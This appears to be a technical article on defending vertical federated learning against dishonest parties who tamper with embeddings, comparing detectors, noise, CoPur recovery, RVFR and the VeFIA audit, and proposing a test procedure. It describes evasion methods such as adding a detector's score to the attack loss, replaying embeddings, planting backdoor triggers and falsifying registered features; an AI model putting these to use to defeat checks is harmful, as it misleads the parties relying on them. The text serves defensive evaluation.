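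Even 89% accuracy may be too low for practical use if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are altered, and a detector correctly classifies 89% of the altered ones and 89% of the honest ones. It flags 89 altered applications and 1,089 honest ones, so 92% of its alarms are false.

Tan and colleagues found that their attack evaded the anomaly detectors they tested and remained effective against three privacy-preserving defences.

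*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* reports a similar failure for three other detectors, VFedAD, P-GAN and VFLIP. The researchers tested them on VeFIT, an attack in which a passive party adds fixed noise to its features and its bottom model. The party tampered with half of the predictions, so flagging predictions at random would have made 50% of the alarms correct. On average, the detectors caught 29% of the tampered predictions, and only about 53% of their alarms were correct.

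The detectors were at a disadvantage because they were designed to catch poisoning during training. VeFIT also penalises the distance between the honest and the altered embedding when it computes the noise, so it targets any detector that relies on that distance. Testing other detectors requires an adaptive attack for each. If a detector gives each embedding an abnormality score, the attacker can add that score to the loss and search for an embedding that reaches the target class and looks normal.

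A designer can make a detector look as strong as they like by adjusting its threshold. In the credit model, for example, B could stop every attack by flagging every application. An evaluation therefore needs to report both the attack's success rate and the share of honest records that the detector rejects at the same threshold.

### Adding noise or leaving parties out

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the embeddings many times and returns the most common prediction. In the credit model, the noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so the most common decision is the same as without noise. With a deep top model the decision can differ, but the method guarantees an unchanged prediction only for changes below a certain size, and a party that writes its own embedding can make a larger change. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that added noise only to the embedding of the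 party known to be dishonest, and it reached just 48.7% on NUS-WIDE.

If B adds fresh noise to each prediction instead of taking a vote, it can slow down an attacker who relies on queries. Qiu and colleagues' search compares pairs of queries that differ by 0.02 in one entry. In the credit model, their scores also differ by 0.02. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each score, the attacker needs about 200 pairs to measure that difference to within 0.01. But the noise also means that an honest applicant with a score of −0.05 would get a loan 31% of the time. The noise offers little protection against a replayed embedding, since the attacker can send one without measuring how the score changes.

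Randomised ablation keeps the embeddings from a random group of parties, sets the others to zero, and makes a prediction. It repeats this for many groups and takes a vote. Dropout is similar, but it discards random entries or units instead of whole parties. On ExtraSensory, each vote uses four of the ten parties, so a single dishonest party is missing from 60% of the votes. If three parties are dishonest, all three are missing from only 17%. In a two-party system, B predicts alone when A is left out, and B presumably joined the collaboration because its own features weren't enough.

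In VFL, a dishonest party A can skip transformations of the raw input, such as blurring an image, because A would have to apply them to its own features. B can transform the embedding it receives, but rounding A's number to one decimal turns 0.48 into 0.5, which still gets the applicant approved.

To test a random defence with gradients, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws of the noise before each step, because a gradient from one draw may help only for that draw.

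### Recovering the honest embeddings

CoPur tries to work out what the dishonest parties would have sent if they were honest. It assumes that honest embeddings, joined end to end, lie on or near a manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space of possible vectors. One party's embedding can then be partly predicted from the others'. CoPur also assumes that only a minority of parties are dishonest, though these can send anything or nothing.

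Suppose five partners each send a lender an estimate of the same applicant's income, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the honest estimates always agree, the manifold is a line on which all five numbers are equal. Four partners send 0.42 and the fifth sends 10. Projecting these numbers onto the line gives their average, 2.34, and the dishonest partner can raise the average without limit by sending a larger number. CoPur instead looks for the point on the line with the smallest total distance to the five numbers, which is their median. The median is 0.42 whatever the fifth partner sends.

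For longer embeddings, write *h*ᵢ for what party *i* sent and *l*ᵢ for its part of the recovered vector. CoPur solves

minimise Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ‖₂, with *l* on the manifold.

The sum includes only the parties that sent something. Because it adds distances without squaring them, the best solution can match most parties exactly and miss one by a lot. Squaring the distances would favour a solution that misses every party by a little, as the average does.

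The procedure has these steps:

1. The server trains an autoencoder on embeddings from honest training. This network compresses each joined vector and then tries to rebuild it. In the experiments, it compressed 240 entries on NUS-WIDE and 320 on ExtraSensory to 150.
2. The server trains the top model on the rebuilt vectors.
3. For each prediction, the server uses gradient descent to find an autoencoder output close to what the parties sent, in up to 100 steps.
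4. It refines the result, and can let it lie slightly off the manifold because the autoencoder is imperfect. About ten steps are enough.
5. It passes the recovered vector through the autoencoder and the top model.

### When the guarantee holds

Take any two points on the manifold and let *v* be the difference between them. Liu and colleagues prove that CoPur recovers the honest embeddings exactly from up to *q* dishonest parties if, for every such *v* and every set *Q* of *q* parties,

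Σ ‖*v*ᵢ‖₂ over the parties outside *Q* > Σ ‖*v*ᵢ‖₂ over the parties in *Q*.

For any set of *q* parties, two different honest records must differ more in the other parties' embeddings than in the set's. If five parties hold the same income estimate and *q* = 2, any difference between two records appears three times outside the set and twice inside it, so the condition holds. With *q* = 3 it fails, and three dishonest parties who agree on a false income would outvote the other two. The condition can never hold if half or more of the parties are dishonest.

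It can also fail with a single dishonest party. If two honest applicants differ only in A's features, then only A's part of *v* is nonzero, and nobody can tell from the other parties' embeddings which applicant is real. In the credit model, the features are independent, so every valid number from A is consistent with every input from B, and CoPur would accept 0.80 as honest. This limits CoPur's use in VFL, because it relies on the other parties' information to fill in for the dishonest party, and companies usually work together when each has information that the others lack.

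The *Supplemental Material for CoPur* acknowledges that the number of dishonest parties a system can tolerate is hard to calculate in general. The operator of an ordinary trained model therefore can't tell from the guarantee how many dishonest parties it covers.

A separate theorem allows for an imperfect autoencoder and limits the distance between the rebuilt honest vector and the recovered one, under a stricter version of the condition above. If smoothing also makes the top model's prediction constant within that distance, the attack cannot change the prediction, although the prediction can still be wrong, as it could have been with honest embeddings. The reported experiments did not use this smoothing because it changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point in most cases, so the full guarantee does not apply to their results.

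Small errors can also be enough for an attacker to change a decision. Suppose the five honest income estimates are 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.46, and the lender approves loans at 0.44 or above. The median is 0.42, so it rejects the applicant. If the partner with the third estimate sends 10 instead, the median becomes 0.45 and the lender approves the loan. CoPur has limited the change to 0.03, but that still reverses the decision. *RIP*, a later paper on collaborative inference, makes the related criticism that malicious influences close to the manifold may remain.

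According to Yang and colleagues, CoPur can't be applied directly to graph-based VFL because the embeddings of linked nodes depend on one another, which makes a suitable manifold hard to learn.

### How strong were the attacks on CoPur?

The PGD attack in the experiments seems not to have been adaptive. The objective Liu and colleagues give for it lowers the top model's loss on the embeddings the parties sent and leaves out the recovery step. The attacker therefore optimises an embedding for a calculation that the defended system doesn't perform. An adaptive attacker would compute the loss after recovery and backpropagate it through the recovery steps.

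The sign-flipping attack comes closer. Liu and colleagues designed it to exploit manifold projection, and it badly damages that defence, but they didn't design it to exploit CoPur's recovery step.

The undefended ExtraSensory model was still 40.4% accurate under an attack with exact gradients and no limit on the embedding, while accuracy with block-wise adversarial training fell to 0.0% under the same kind of attack. The attack may have needed more than its 30 steps, or the dishonest party may have had little influence because it held only the time of day. The phone's accelerometer is much more informative about whether someone is sitting, and Liu and colleagues note that losing it did more harm than losing the phone-state features. An attack through the party with the accelerometer might give a less favourable result.

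CoPur weakened before half of the parties were dishonest. On ExtraSensory, its accuracy stayed high when three of the ten parties flipped and amplified their embeddings, but clearly dropped with four. Missing data can also lower accuracy. On NUS-WIDE, accuracy under the PGD attack fell from 83.7% to 71.8% when another party sent nothing, because CoPur had fewer honest embeddings to use for recovery.

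CoPur's clean accuracy on ExtraSensory is 85.7%, slightly above the undefended model's 83.5%. Its main drawback is that each prediction takes a few seconds, which may be acceptable for a loan decision but not for a card payment. The delay also makes query attacks slow to test. At three seconds per prediction, 2,000 queries on one record take 100 minutes, and a tester who stops early may mistake the delay for robustness.

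### Protecting the training as well

CoPur assumes that training is honest, which suits sensors owned by one organisation better than it suits independent companies. In *RVFR* (2021), Liu, Xie and colleagues used a similar recovery step but also tried to protect training. The server trains with each party separately so that a dishonest one can't affect the others' bottom models. It then fits an autoencoder that treats a small share of the training records as corrupted, cleans the embeddings, and trains the top model on the result.

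In the experiments, the last party planted a backdoor by training its bottom model to react to a trigger in the text features of NUS-WIDE. The attack counted as successful if the trigger produced the label "buildings".

| Defence | Accuracy, 4 parties | Backdoor success, 4 parties | Accuracy, 2 parties | Backdoor success, 2 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 49.3% | 86.6% | 99.3% |
| Noise on the gradients | 85.3% | 31.7% | 82.4% | 35.3% |
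| Sending only part of each gradient | 86.2% | 12.7% | 84.4% | 23.5% |
| RVFR | 83.5% | 3.6% | 86.2% | 9.5% |

RVFR reduced the backdoor's success the most in both settings, but it lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points with four parties and 0.4 with two. These results provide little evidence about altered embeddings at prediction time, because the dishonest party sent only what its backdoored model produced and didn't search for the embedding most likely to survive the recovery step.

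The recovery guarantee also doesn't cover the two-party test, because it requires more than half of the parties to be honest and only one of the two is. RVFR probably succeeds there because the training data was cleaned, so the top model may never have learned the trigger. An attacker who acts only at prediction time, by optimising an embedding, doesn't depend on that trigger.

### Auditing the computation

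Instead of judging whether an embedding looks honest, the active party can check how the passive party computed it. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* proposes an audit called VeFIA, with VeFIT as the attack to catch. When the passive party tampered with every prediction, VeFIT lowered accuracy by 34.49 percentage points on average:

| Dataset | Honest accuracy | Accuracy under VeFIT |
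|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.97% | 54.22% |
| Credit Card Fraud Detection | 97.97% | 48.64% |
| Medical-MNIST (medical images) | 97.26% | 61.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.99% | 34.67% |

Accuracy fell to around 50% on the first two tasks, which each have two classes. VeFIT adds the same noise to every record, so it may push nearly all records into one class, which would give about 50% accuracy if the classes are balanced.

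VeFIA relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose programs and data the machine's owner can't read or change. With A as the passive party and B as the active party, it works as follows:

1. Before the parties match their records, the protected environment on A's machine computes a hash of A's data. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes.
2. After training, B checks the model's accuracy on records it has chosen secretly, and the environment stores a hash of the model's weights.
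3. At prediction time, A computes all the embeddings on its ordinary hardware.
4. B secretly sends the protected environment the IDs of a random sample of these records. The environment checks the hashes and runs the first layers of A's bottom model, and a coordinator runs the rest.
5. B compares the results with what A sent. A mismatch shows that A tampered with the computation.

The coordinator takes over the later layers because the protected environment is slow. To stop the coordinator from reconstructing A's features, the parties train the model so that the first layers' output reveals less about them. This lowered accuracy by 0.51 percentage points on average.

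If A tampers with a share *K* of *N* predictions and B checks a share *W*, the chance that B checks at least one tampered prediction is

1 − C(*N* − *KN*, *WN*) / C(*N*, *WN*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The researchers set *W* so that the audit takes as long as the ordinary computation and adds no delay.

| Dataset | Predictions | Share checked | Tampered share needed for 99.99% detection |
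|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | 0.11% |
| Credit Card Fraud Detection | 170,589 | 39.6% | 0.011% |
| Medical-MNIST | 17,687 | 0.42% | 11.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | 16.15% |

The paper reports that VeFIA detects tampering with 99.99% probability once it affects 5.4% of predictions. That figure is an average of measured thresholds, which obscures the gap between the small tabular models and the larger image models. The thresholds in the table, calculated from the formula, average 7.0%. The formula is exact for random sampling, so the measured values are probably lower because the experiments used too few trials. On CIFAR-10, the measured threshold was 11.21%, at which the formula gives a detection probability of about 99.8%.

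These thresholds are appropriate for attacks meant to ruin many predictions. An attacker who wants one loan approved needs to tamper with only one prediction, which B catches with probability *W*. *W* is more than one in three for the tabular models but about one in 290 for the CIFAR-10 model, where checking every prediction would take roughly 290 times as long as the default audit.

In the experiments, the audit raised no false alarms, and every tampered prediction in the checked sample produced a mismatch. The audit depends on the protected hardware being secure and on a coordinator that doesn't collude with A. The paper's threat model excludes attacks that leak data from such hardware.

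### Correct computation on false features

VeFIA can show that A ran the agreed model on the data it registered, which rules out a made-up embedding and changes to the bottom model after training. VeFIA doesn't show that the registered data is true. If A registers the features (1, 0) for an applicant whose real features are (0.5, 0.6), the protected environment correctly computes 0.80 and the hashes match. The check also passes if A is honest but the applicant lied on a form.

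The researchers argue that A gains little by falsifying data before registration, because it doesn't yet know which records the parties will use for training and which for prediction. Widespread changes would also make the trained model less accurate, and B could refuse to work with A. This deters large-scale tampering, but A could falsify 20 customers' records out of 20,000 without visibly affecting accuracy. If A only wants those 20 people to get loans, it has little need to predict which other records the parties will use.

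Registration before training also works poorly when the data changes. In the paper's example, a bank uses the system to check card payments as they happen, and the details of future payments don't exist when the environment computes the hash. The parties would have to let A register new data continuously, which gives A a new chance to register false data each time.

B needs evidence from outside A's control to check the features themselves. For example, an employer could sign a salary record, and the protected environment could check the signature before using the record. This check still depends on the employer telling the truth. A test of an audit should therefore include false features that A registers before the first hash, as well as embeddings altered afterwards.

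### A test procedure

1. Train the model without the defence and attack it until more steps, queries or starting points no longer raise the success rate. If the attack barely works here, a low success rate against the defended model means little.
2. Measure both models on honest inputs. Besides accuracy, record how many honest applications the defence rejects and how long each prediction takes. If the defence requires retraining, train several models with and without it, so that ordinary variation between runs doesn't pass for a cost or a benefit.
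3. Run the original attack on the defended model, with the same limits on the attacker's changes and the same records.
4. Adapt the attack to the defence:

| Defence | Change to the attack |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training or fine-tuning | Search again from the start on the retrained model |
| Detector | Add the detector's score to the loss, or keep only inputs that pass |
| Random noise or random groups of parties | Average the gradient over many draws |
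| Recovery of embeddings | Compute the loss after recovery, and also replay real embeddings from the target class |
| Audit of a random sample | Alter very few predictions, and falsify features before registration |

5. Compare the adapted attack with the original. If the original does better, the adapted version needs more work, since a real attacker could use either. Some defences give no useful gradient, for instance because they round the embedding. In that case, try a query attack or compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.
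6. Repeat the strongest attack through the most influential parties, on records that played no part in tuning the attack or the defence. Count rejected records separately. A rejection defeats an attacker who wants a loan approved, but it may be exactly what an attacker wants who is trying to block a rival's customers.
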